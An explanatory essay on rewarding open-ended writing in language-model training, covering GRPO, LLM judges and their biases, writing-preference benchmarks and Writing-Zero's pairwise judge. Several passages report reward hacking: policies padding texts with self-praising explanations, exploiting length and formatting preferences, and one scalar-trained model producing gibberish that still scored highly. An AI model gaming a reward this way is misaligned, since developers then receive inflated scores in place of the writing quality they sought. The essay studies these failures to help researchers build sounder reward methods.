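# Can the quality of open-ended writing be rewarded without a fallible judge?

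## How writing is rewarded in training, and how a judge can be wrong

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across a very large body of existing text. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes something, some procedure scores the text, and an update makes the model more likely to produce texts like the high-scoring ones. Researchers call the score the reward and the model being trained the policy.

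Reinforcement learning has worked best on mathematics and programming, where a short program can compute the reward by comparing an answer with the key or by running the code. No such program exists for a story or an essay, so developers use a judge, meaning a person or a model that scores or compares texts. Because training can require millions of scores, the judge is nearly always another language model (an "LLM judge"). That judge can be wrong, and long training against it tends to expose its errors. Several research groups have therefore tried to improve the judge or to reward writing without one.

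### One round of training

A round begins with a prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lighthouse keeper. The policy produces several different stories, because it picks each word partly at random. Each story gets a reward. The update then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word choices in the higher-scoring stories more probable and those in the lower-scoring ones less probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training with 32 questions per step and 16 sampled texts per question, or 512 texts to score at each step. The company's experimental R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps, for a total of more than five million scored texts.

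How hard the update should push on a story that scored 7 depends on what else the policy might have written. An older method trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the score to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and uses the average of the group instead. For each text it computes an "advantage":

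advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four stories score 6, 7, 7 and 8, the mean is 7 and the deviations from it are −1, 0, 0 and 1. The squared deviations average 0.5, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the last story's word choices more likely and the first story's less likely, and the two in between have almost no effect.

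A judge that scores every story two points too high does no harm, because GRPO subtracts the mean score. But scores of 6.9, 7, 7 and 7.1 produce the same advantages as 6, 7, 7 and 8, so a judge's slight preference has as much effect as a strong one when the stories are otherwise close. If all four stories score 7, the policy learns nothing from the round. GRPO also caps how much one update can gain from changing a word's probability, and it applies a penalty when the policy drifts from a reference copy of the model. Both slow the policy's movement towards whatever the judge scores highly, but neither can correct the judge's errors.

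### A sum and a story

If the prompt asks for 17 + 25, a program can compare the final answer with 42 and return 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. A reward that a fixed procedure computes from checkable facts is called a verifiable reward. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a spectrum that runs from mathematics and code, through questions with looser reference answers, to creative writing and open conversation, where no reference answer exists. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes much the same division. DeepSeek used rules to score whatever rules could validate, while for creative writing a trained model scored the response based on the request and the response itself.

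Programs that grade tasks with easily checked answers can also make errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. A checker that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, and four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the right answer. The direction of the error matters more than its existence, because rejecting a correct answer wastes a chance to learn, whereas accepting a wrong one rewards a mistake that the policy may then repeat. On one set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

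Programs lose this advantage when they test a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what developers want. For example, a word counter counts the words in a story perfectly, but the count doesn't measure whether the story is good.

Unlike a sum, a story has no correct answer against which to check a judge's verdict. A judge's "error" can therefore only mean that its verdict differs from that of some set of readers, and readers disagree with one another.

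### Reward models, pairwise judges and rubrics

The usual answer to the missing key is to collect choices. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and after many thousands of such choices developers train a reward model, which assigns a single number to a text so as to predict what people would pick. Most reward models for writing, as Jia and colleagues note, still rest on a formula that goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. If the model gives text A the score a and text B the score b, then

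probability that A is preferred = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% probability that a reader chooses A. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference matters, and equal scores give 50%. Training raises the probability that the formula assigns to the choices people actually made, so if readers keep choosing A over B, the gap between the two scores widens. The final score only summarises which texts people chose over which others in the training data, although it looks like a grade.

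A model can also make the choices. To train *DeepSeek-R1* on general requests, DeepSeek used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses that its own earlier model had judged. The team queried that earlier model four times per pair, shuffling the order of the two responses, and averaged the verdicts. They then dropped pairs whose scores were too close and balanced the lengths of winners and losers across the dataset. These precautions suggest that the team expected the judge to be inconsistent, especially on close calls, and to be swayed by the order and length of the responses.

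A language model can also judge directly from written instructions. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes the common arrangements. A pointwise judge scores one text at a time, perhaps from 1 to 5, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two. Either can use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted. A rubric for the lighthouse story might give 3 points if the keeper wants something, 2 if the ending follows from earlier events and 1 if the dialogue sounds spoken. A story that meets only the first and last criteria earns 4 of 6 points, or 0.67. In practice, a language model often writes the rubric too.

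Rubrics make the standard visible, which is an improvement over a single opaque number. They also add a way to fail, because the judge may misapply a criterion or correctly apply the wrong one. Gupta and Joshi point out that a better judge fixes only the first problem.

### Random error and shared bias

Suppose a judge's scores are off by about one point at random. Averaging over 100 independent comparisons reduces the error to about a tenth of a point, because random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the judge instead adds half a point to every long story, averaging does not reduce that error, however many comparisons are made.

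The four stories in the earlier example have fair scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8. If the weakest story is also very long, and a judge that favors length gives it a 9, the advantages become +1.51, −0.90, −0.90 and +0.30. The worst story now has the largest advantage, so GRPO trains the policy to write more like it.

In experiments on mathematics, the outcome depended mainly on whether the policy could find and reproduce the checker's error, and much less on how often the checker erred at the outset. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard test even though the experimenters had flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. With clean rewards it reached 75.85%. In another experiment, the checker wrongly rewarded any response that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. When a similar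 false reward was given only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it.

Random errors in the reward do not always average out. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows mathematically that noise weakens the learning signal and can leave the policy worse at the end of training. In the experiments with flipped rewards, another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped. Consistent errors, meanwhile, are not always harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a policy can get stuck for a long time on mediocre outputs, so a reward that scores those outputs too low may speed up training. A judge that scores competent but dull stories too low might therefore help. However, nearly all the training evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model, so applying these findings to fiction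 is an inference.

Adding judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes, as language models do. A panel's unanimous verdict on a story is therefore much weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on about 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), converts to about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a bank of ten judges was equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

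### What judges tend to favour

Judges are commonly reported to be biased by a text's length, position, polish and origin. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured several of these biases in five models from 2024 and 2025, using pairs of texts that a fair judge should call a tie. For length, the bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer text minus the share in which it picked the shorter one. It ranged from +0.44 in Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 in Claude Sonnet 4, which leaned towards the shorter text. The old rule that judges prefer long answers therefore holds for only some models.

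Formatting had the largest effect. When two answers had the same content but only one used markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type), the bias towards the formatted version ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. Across 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted text 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human comparison was small, and stories seldom have bullet points, but it shows that formatting alone can influence a model judge far more than a human reader.

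Studies disagree about whether judges favor the text they see first. Soumik found almost no such tendency (0.04 at most), but Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the first of two pieces of writing higher about 60% of the time. This may be because Soumik showed the judge two identical texts, where a tie is the obvious verdict, while Jia's team used real pairs. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found that some models are still sensitive to order. This bias is the easiest to cancel, since one can ask the judge twice, reversing the order the second time.

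A judge's preference for model-written text is harder to establish. *MM-JudgeBias* reports that judges tend to score their own outputs higher, whereas Soumik finds that the pattern varies by model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains that a judge may score its own text higher because the text is better. Even when the judge did not write the text, if it and the policy learned similar habits of style, the reward may favour those habits over a person's odder sentences, and a reader could not detect this from the score.

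Biases like these are predictable, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a policy may learn to exploit them when a judge supplies its reward. Raising the reward without improving the quality it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Jia and colleagues describe a form of it specific to writing, in which a model appends a long explanation of how perfectly its text meets the request when it does not. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward from the preference-trained model kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, and DeepSeek used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage.

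### What "without a fallible judge" can mean

The phrase has at least three readings, and a method can satisfy one while failing the others.

Rewarding writing without a fallible judge can mean using a formula or program to compute the reward during training. In *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, DeepSeek rewarded the proportion of words in the target language to stop the model from mixing Chinese and English in its reasoning. The count is exact, but choosing this formula still required human judgment, because someone had decided beforehand that mixed languages read badly and that preventing the mixing was worth a slight loss in performance.

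Rewarding writing without a fallible judge can also mean using a judge that never errs. This is a reasonable goal when checking a sum, but a story may have no correct verdict if good readers disagree about it. A more modest goal is a judge whose errors the policy cannot find and exploit. The evidence on random error suggests that such a judge would be nearly as useful as one that never errs.

The strictest reading of the question allows no human judgment anywhere. The policy might instead be rewarded for the agreement among its own answers or for its confidence in them. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examined this approach on problems with known answers. One common scheme samples many answers and rewards those that match the majority. If 60% of the samples share the same wrong answer and 30% are right, the wrong ones earn full reward, the right ones earn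 nothing, and 90% of the rewards are mistaken. Training then makes the policy more confident in the wrong answer. In the paper's controlled tests, too much reward for wrong answers did more damage than too little for right ones. Even this scheme depends on people, because they wrote the text from which the model first learned and usually chose the prompts.

A claim that a method has removed the judge can therefore mostly be assessed by asking four questions: what exactly earns the reward, where human judgment enters, what could raise the reward without better writing, and who checked the result. The general-purpose reward in *DeepSeek-R1* goes to text that resembles what DeepSeek's earlier model preferred. Human judgment enters mainly through the prompts and whatever that earlier model had learned from people. The policy can exploit any of that model's preferences except those for order and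 length, which the team tried to neutralise. DeepSeek bases its claim of strength in writing on two benchmarks where GPT-4 Turbo, another language model, picks the winner. People did the choosing only on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between anonymous answers to whatever they ask.

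## LitBench: how often a judge agrees with readers

Although a story has no correct verdict, researchers can measure how often a judge picks the story that readers preferred. They set aside pairs of texts with known human preferences, show the judge both texts in each pair and count the matches. The share of matches is the judge's accuracy, and guessing scores 50%. This accuracy depends a good deal on whose preferences the pairs record.

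### Turning votes into pairs

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its preferences from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in reply to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. Two stories for the same prompt make a pair, and the one with more votes counts as the winner. The training set has 43,827 pairs from stories posted before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 pairs from later stories.

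Raw votes favor stories posted early, which collect votes before their rivals exist, so the team kept a pair only if the winner was posted after the loser. This removes the advantage of a head start, but it also discards every pair in which the earlier story won, including those where it was better. The team also dropped stories that had fewer than 10 votes, were under 50 words or were over 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models process), along with pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the team discarded pairs until winners were shorter as often as they were longer.

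To check the filters, the team trained the same small reward model on looser versions of the data. Trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule, the model scored only 65% on the test set. Trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but no correction for length, it scored 70% and mostly gave the longer story the higher score. The model did better when trained on the much smaller filtered set, though some of that advantage is to be expected because the test pairs had passed through the same filters.

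Filtering can't fix every problem with using votes to measure quality. The conference version of *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) lists social dynamics, humor and an author's existing reputation among the things that may earn votes, and the preprint notes that Reddit's users reportedly skew male, educated and middle-aged. A vote also shows only that someone liked one story, and that person may never have opened the other.

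Votes do carry some information about the writing. A simple model using 32 automatically extracted features of the texts predicted the winner 61.2% of the time. Characters' inner thoughts and witty dialogue counted in a story's favor, while long stretches of world-building counted against it. When the team read 50 pairs, the winners often had a twist or a good joke. The votes seem to reflect a real standard of quality, but only that of one forum.

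### Scores on the Reddit pairs

The best of ten untrained judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% and GPT-4.1 70%, while two small open models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 58% and 60%. The team showed each judge every pair in both orders and chose the instructions that worked best for each family of models. Three of the six candidate instructions asked the judge to predict Reddit votes, so some of the agreement may come from knowing what the forum likes.

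Reward models trained on the 43,827 pairs did better. One built on Llama-8B with the Bradley–Terry formula agreed with readers 78% of the time, and a generative reward model, which reads both stories and outputs the letter of the better one, did equally well.

Asking the generative model to write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%. Fein and colleagues suggest that reasoning, which helps in mathematics, adds noise when a model judges a narrative. Alternatively, the model may have learned to reason like a weaker judge, because it learned from explanations by GPT-4.1, which scored only 70% on the same test. The untrained judges all wrote explanations before giving a verdict, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning lowers their accuracy too.

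The team then tested the Llama-8B reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each batch. Forty-six British and American crowd workers compared the two, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. In the preprint, they chose the story the model rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41%. The conference version gives 56.4% and 43.6%. The preprint also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance on this test, but the conference version omits that claim.

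This result is weak, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, yet the reward model beat a coin toss by only six or seven percentage points. Part of the drop from 78% comes from measuring agreement with individual readers, whose judgments vary more than vote totals do. The stories were also different, since the reward model was trained on human-written stories and was now scoring model-written ones.

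### StoryAlign and WritingPreferenceBench

*STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. The judge must pick the best of four stories, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-4o was the best existing judge at 66.3%, and the team's own reward model, StoryReward-Qwen, reached 75.0%. That score is harder to reach here than on pairs, because picking the best of four means getting three comparisons right. If the comparisons were independent, which they aren't quite, a judge would need about 91% on each to reach 75% overall.

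The labels depend heavily on language models, however. In 509 of the 1,133 test items, the winner is a human-written story that annotators confirmed as the best. In the other 624, language models wrote all four stories, and four other language models ranked them. People ranked the stories in the 230 cases where those rankings diverged. In the remaining 394, people only checked the models' ranking, which stood if they couldn't decide. One LLM scoring method the team tried picked the labeled winner 94% of the time when models wrote all the stories, but only 54% when a person wrote the winner. The 94% may partly reflect agreement between the models used for scoring and those that ranked the stories.

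Human choices are scarcer still in the training data. Of roughly 100,000 pairs, about 6,000 compare two human-written stories by their popularity with readers. Another 30,000 pair a human story with a copy that a language model deliberately made worse, for instance by changing the ending. About 10,000 compare two model-written continuations, only one of which drew on the human author's continuation. In the remaining pairs, which make up more than half, a language model picked the winner or the team assumed that a larger model had written the better story.

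The team had first trained a reward model with human stories as winners and model-written ones as losers. It scored below 30%, barely better than guessing. Xia and colleagues think it learned superficial differences in language and ignored quality. The final version may still have some of this problem, because the stories it selects contain more extremely short and extremely long sentences than the stories the benchmark labels best.

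*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark designed to remove the easy clues to which text is better. Its 1,800 pairs, in English and Chinese, contain only texts that passed a screening for factual errors, serious grammatical errors and failures to follow the prompt. Annotators with eight hours of training scored each text from 0 to 3, and a pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner and the scores differed by at least one point. Fourteen LLM judges agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average, which is close to guessing. The best of them on English texts, Doubao-1.5-Pro, reached 68.7%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%.

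LitBench describes its pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 962 and 792, so some very long winners account for much of the gap. Length may therefore still help a judge pick the preferred text.

The paper's headline figures are 81.8% for reward models that reason before deciding and 52.7% for those that output only a number. But the 81.8% comes from just one of three reasoning models, and only on English texts. The other two scored 56.8% and 62.5% on the same texts. Together with the drop on the Reddit pairs, this suggests that reasoning alone doesn't make a model a good judge of writing, though one reasoning model did very well.

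### Learning from a writer's edits

A vote or a score covers a whole text, whereas an edit shows what a writer would change. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and professional writers revised. Each paragraph had quality scores from 1 to 10 for the versions before and after revision. The team trained a small reward model to score paragraphs and to prefer the revised version. The human judgment behind the reward is a professional's revision, although the model saw only the two finished versions, not the individual changes.

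The reward model averaged 74.3% on a benchmark of five datasets, but its scores varied widely. It scored 99.8% on pairs that set *New Yorker* fiction by well-known authors against model-written imitations. Nobody judged those pairs; the benchmark counts the author's text as the better one by default. A commercial detector of AI-written text scored 100% on them, so a reward model could do well there just by recognizing machine-written text. The reward model scored 67.3% on pairs of human-written texts, in which a student had imitated an established author's paragraph, and 51.0% on votes from Chatbot Arena.

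The expert study is better evidence. Language models wrote 100 drafts, and a second model produced 20 edited versions of each. Nine professional writers ranked three texts per draft: the original, a random edit and the edit that the reward model scored highest. The top-scoring edit had the best average rank, 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original. The experts' preferences matched the reward model's 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores differed by more than one point. An individual expert agreed with it 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% when the gap exceeded three points. The size of the gap therefore indicates how likely an expert is to agree, which isn't true of every judge's scores.

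Two of these reward models do much worse on another team's test. On the StoryAlign benchmark, the edit-trained model scored 24.0%, slightly below guessing, though it had learned from paragraphs of 150 to 400 words and now had to compare whole stories. Fein and colleagues ran their own reward model on the five datasets that Chakrabarty and colleagues had assembled. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth, where both texts were human. Untrained judges vary as well, as the results for DeepSeek-R1 show:

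| Test | Source of the preferences | DeepSeek-R1 | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit pairs, Fein and colleagues | Forum votes | 71.0% | 78% |
| English pairs, *Beyond Correctness* | Trained annotators | 49.3% | 81.8% |
| Five datasets, Chakrabarty and colleagues | Experts, crowd votes and authors' standing | 46.0% | 74.3% |

It makes little sense, then, to call a judge "73% accurate" at judging writing without naming the readers and the kind of text.

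All these scores come from 2024 and 2025 models and can date quickly. On the *New Yorker* pairs, GPT-4o chose the human author only 7.5% of the time, while the later o3 did so 67.7% of the time. The 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore best read as the score of the strongest untrained judge in one 2025 comparison. Later papers test other judges on the same pairs. *EnGRICH* (2026) runs reward models based on Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B on all 2,480 Reddit test pairs, in both orders, and on the Chatbot Arena votes. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench.

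### The ceiling when readers disagree

No judge can agree with every reader, and the highest score a judge can expect depends on how many readers label each pair of stories. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of readers prefer the same story. A perfect judge, one that always picks the majority's favorite, will agree with a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time, while two random readers will agree with each other only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If each label is instead the majority verdict of three readers, the same judge will agree with 78% of the labels. It still falls short of 100% because small panels sometimes go against the wider majority.

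The 57% from the crowd workers and the 66% from the professional writers may therefore be closer to the maximum than they look. How close depends on how evenly readers split on each pair, which we can't tell from the averages. The maximum for the Reddit pairs is equally hard to work out, because a story's vote total doesn't record how many people read both stories and preferred the other one.

Disagreement among readers, however, is a poor explanation for the low scores on WritingPreferenceBench. The benchmark includes only pairs with a clear winner, and in English the preferred texts averaged 2.9 out of 3, against 1.6 for the rejected ones. High agreement should therefore be possible, yet most judges did little better than guessing. But the annotators had detailed standards for each genre, while the judges' instructions mentioned only creativity, style and emotional resonance, so a fuller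 prompt might raise the judges' scores.

### From a test set to training

A judge that does well on a fixed test may still be a poor source of reward. Benchmarks tend to leave out close calls by requiring a minimum gap in votes or scores. Training compares stories by the same policy, so many of its comparisons are close, and GRPO amplifies even slight differences in score. During training, the edit-trained reward model's agreement may therefore be nearer the 55% it reaches on small gaps than its 74.3% average.

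A test also counts every mistake equally, while training reinforces the mistakes that raise a policy's reward. A judge might give top marks to any story whose narrator turns out to be a dog. If one test story in a thousand ends that way, the flaw can change the judge's accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. But a policy that happens to produce this ending during training will be rewarded each time it does, and may soon use it in every story. The documented preferences of real judges are less strange but just as easy to exploit. A policy could score higher with a reward model trained on Reddit votes by adding a twist to every story, or with StoryReward-Qwen by mixing very short sentences with very long ones.

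The three teams that built these reward models tested them by having them choose among finished drafts, not by using them to train a writer. Selection is a much easier test for a judge because the writer never adapts to its scores. In the largest such test with human rankings, Xia and colleagues had a language model write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. People ranked StoryReward's choice below a rival reward model's in fewer than 30% of cases. That is good evidence for using StoryReward to pick the best of 16 drafts, but it doesn't show what a model would write after thousands of training updates based on its scores. Test accuracy can also be misleading, since the less accurate judge in the Writing-Zero experiments trained the better writer.

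## Writing-Zero: a judge that compares two texts at a time

Writing-Zero is a writing model that Jia and colleagues at Alibaba trained in 2025. They started from Qwen3-32B-Base, which had only learned to predict text, and taught it to write by reinforcement learning, without first training it on sample responses. The reward came from a second copy of the base model, which they had trained to compare two texts. The writer and the judge stayed separate, whereas Kimi K2 grades its own writing.

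### The choices behind the judge

The judge's standard of good writing comes from about 200,000 in-house preference pairs, of which about 30,000 concern writing. The team trained a scalar reward model, which gives each text a single score, on all 200,000. They then used it to re-score the writing pairs and kept about 10,000 in which the preferred text scored high and clearly above the other.

This filter probably removed many careless labels. But it would also have removed any pair where a reader preferred a plain, odd story and the scalar model scored a polished one higher. The pairwise judge was therefore trained mostly on pairs where the scalar model's scores matched the human choice.

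### Principles, a critique and two scores

The judge receives a request, two responses and four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness. It adds criteria specific to the request, critiques both responses on each criterion and assigns the criteria weights that add up to 100%. It then calculates a weighted score out of 10 for each response.

Jia and colleagues print one of the judge's verdicts in full. The prompt asked for an essay on a fable about two ants, one of which keeps climbing a wall and falling off while the other walks around it and finds food. The first response discussed perseverance and ingenuity. The second argued that the process matters more than the result, and never mentioned the ants. Few readers would disagree with the judge's scores of 9.54 for the first and 4.5 for the second.

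The judge scored the two essays 8 and 6 for originality but gave originality no weight. Instruction-following, usefulness, relevance and understanding of the theme made up 60% of the score, while language made up 12%. (The judge also made a small slip, since the weighted terms for the better essay add up to 9.55.) On a request like this, a writer trained against the judge would gain much more from sticking to the assignment than from being original.

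### Training the judge to match recorded choices

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the first demonstrations. The team showed it 1,000 pairs in both orders and kept the 500 for which its verdict matched the recorded preference both times. They trained the judge on these demonstrations, then with reinforcement learning. A critique received +1 if it gave the preferred text the higher score, −1 for the lower score, and 0 for a tie. A separate reward kept the scores between 0 and 10.

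The team also reduced the judge's reward for a correct verdict when its two scores were close. A correct verdict with a gap of half a point earned 0.25, and the full +1 required a gap of two points, while a wrong verdict received −1 whatever the gap. This encouraged the judge to score the two texts far apart, although the writer's reward later depended only on which score was higher.

After training on the demonstrations, the judge tended to favor the second text, whereas the team had found that Claude tended to favor the first. With further training, the judge chose each position about 50% of the time on average, but individual batches still leaned one way or the other. The team therefore gave more weight to correct verdicts for the position the judge chose less often. If the judge picks the second text in 60 of 100 comparisons, a correct verdict for the first text counts 60/50 = 1.2 times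 as much as usual, and a correct verdict for the second counts 40/50 = 0.8 times as much. This weighting made the swings smaller, but it corrects only for order and would not remove a preference for long or ornate texts.

Jia and colleagues had to stop training the judge early because finding usable pairs took too long. They skipped pairs on which the sampled critiques were all right or all wrong, since equal rewards give GRPO no training signal, and late in training this ruled out more than 95% of pairs. Accuracy on the test pairs had not clearly levelled off, and they think the judge they went on to use could probably have been better.

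### BRPO: one of the writer's own texts as the reference

GRPO needs comparable scores for a whole group of texts, which a pairwise judge doesn't provide. Comparing each text in a group of 16 with every other would take 120 comparisons. Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO) instead picks one of the 16 at random as a temporary reference and compares the rest with it, which takes 15 comparisons. *Open Rubric System* (2026) notes that the number of comparisons therefore grows linearly with group size rather than quadratically. A text gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't. BRPO uses that number directly as the advantage, with no averaging or division.

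The four lighthouse stories have fair scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8. If one of the 7s is the reference, the 8 earns +1 and the 6 earns −1, while the other 7 could earn either. If the 6 is the reference, the other three all earn +1, so the update doesn't favor the best story over the two 7s. Over many rounds, the effect of which story is chosen as the reference evens out, and a story's average reward reflects its rank in the group. It doesn't reflect the size of the story's lead, because a story slightly better than the reference earns as much as a far better one.

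Lopsided groups carry little information, and they can do harm if the reference won or lost because the judge overreacted to a superficial feature. BRPO therefore drops a group if the absolute value of its total reward exceeds 0.6 times the number of texts. A group of 16 stays in if 12 texts beat the reference, but not if 13 do.

The team considered using the best text from an earlier round as the reference, but decided against it because the model soon writes better than that, and beating the text then teaches it little. *R2-Write* (2026) instead has a judge compare each of its model's outputs with a fixed, high-quality text. A sibling text keeps the comparison close, but beating it only shows that the model has done better than usual. If all 16 stories end with the same dull epiphany, comparing them with each other won't penalize that ending.

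### The less accurate judge trained the better writer

On 1,036 in-house pairs of creative and cultural writing, the pairwise judge agreed with the recorded preference 57.5% of the time and the scalar reward model 64.7%. On 831 pairs of everyday copy, such as messages to friends and social media posts, they agreed with it 54.8% and 62.8% of the time. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to data, since the scalar model was trained on all 200,000 pairs.

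They then trained writing models with both. WritingBench, a public benchmark, uses a language model to score texts out of 10 against criteria generated for each request. In the in-house test, a reward model called Eval RM scores responses to 211 requests. Writing-R1, in the last row below, received the same pairwise training as Writing-Zero but started from a model already trained on sample responses.

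| Model | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, scalar reward with GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base model, pairwise judge with BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned model, scalar reward with GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned model, pairwise judge with BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The 8.87 is the highest WritingBench score in the comparison, above DeepSeek-R1's 8.55. But the team noticed early on that this model's responses were degenerating into largely unreadable gibberish, and they crossed the score out as probably inflated. The policy had never trained against WritingBench's judge, so whatever it had learned to exploit in the scalar reward model apparently worked on that judge too. This makes a high WritingBench score weak evidence of quality for any writer trained against a language model.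 Eval RM did better, but it still gave the same model more than twice the base model's score.

The scalar-trained model also padded its texts. They averaged 1,872 in length, against 1,292 for Writing-Zero (the team doesn't give the unit). The self-justification appended to them averaged 417 for the scalar-trained model and 58 for Writing-Zero, so it could account for more than half of the difference. Pairwise training didn't eliminate the padding. When asked for a farewell card for a cat of 15 years, Writing-R1 wrote one poem and then a five-point note on its design choices. The scalar-trained version wrote four cards and a four-point note.

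People compared only the models that started from the fine-tuned model, using 166 prompts. They judged Writing-R1 better than its starting model on 47 prompts, the same on 106 and worse on 13, a clear improvement. Against the scalar-trained version, it was better on 28, the same on 120 and worse on 18. If those two models were equally good, chance alone would split the 46 prompts with a winner at least that unevenly almost one time in five. The human evidence that the pairwise judge trains a better writer than the scalar model is therefore weak, and the claim rests mostly on Eval RM.

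The cause of the difference is also unclear, because the two training runs used different algorithms and different judges, and the judges were trained on different amounts of data. One plausible explanation, which Jia and colleagues did not test, is that the scalar model's mistakes were easier to exploit. A closing paragraph of self-praise might raise a single overall score whatever comes before it, whereas a judge that has to write out a critique has more chances to detect that the text ignored the request.

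A later experiment also found that a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better writer. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a large judge on Reddit votes, then trained smaller pairwise judges to reproduce its verdicts. The smaller judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate at every size than those that answered at once. But the ones that answered at once trained the better writer in seven of eight matched settings, according to the large judge's ratings. One reasoning judge also trained a better writer when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

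Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that the large judge behind these ratings also answers without reasoning and belongs to the same Qwen3 family, so it may share the biases of the judges that came out ahead. When a different Qwen model compared 80 pairs of the resulting texts, it preferred the writers trained by answer-only judges 42 times, which is close to chance. In one setting, when a writer trained by an answer-only judge reached its highest ratings, 94% of its texts began with the same line.

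The critique-writing judge did better at Alibaba, but the reasoning judges usually did worse here, so we can't conclude from these two experiments whether a judge should reason. The experiments suggest that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor way to choose a judge for training, although a learned model did most of the scoring in both.

### Eight votes and the same mistakes

One can ask a language-model judge the same question several times and take the majority verdict. If each vote were independently right 57.5% of the time, at least five of eight votes would be right in about 53.6% of cases, and the votes would tie in about 25%. Breaking ties at random would get half of them right, bringing the accuracy to about 66%.

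Jia and colleagues measured 59.2% with eight votes, a gain of 1.7 points where independent errors would have allowed 8.5. Most of the judge's errors must therefore repeat from one vote to the next, and on a large share of the pairs it prefers the wrong text nearly every time. A policy can also learn to exploit errors of this kind. Some of them may be pairs where the recorded preference was eccentric, which voting can't fix either. On the everyday copy, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 57.6%, about half of the gain that independent errors would allow.

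The judge's training also suggests that it has little to gain from voting, because it nearly always agreed with itself. By the end, the team was skipping more than 95% of the training pairs because the critiques sampled for each pair were all right or all wrong. The judge had seen those pairs before, so its consistency on them may be partly memorization. Raychev and colleagues likewise found only modest gains from 5 or 16 votes.

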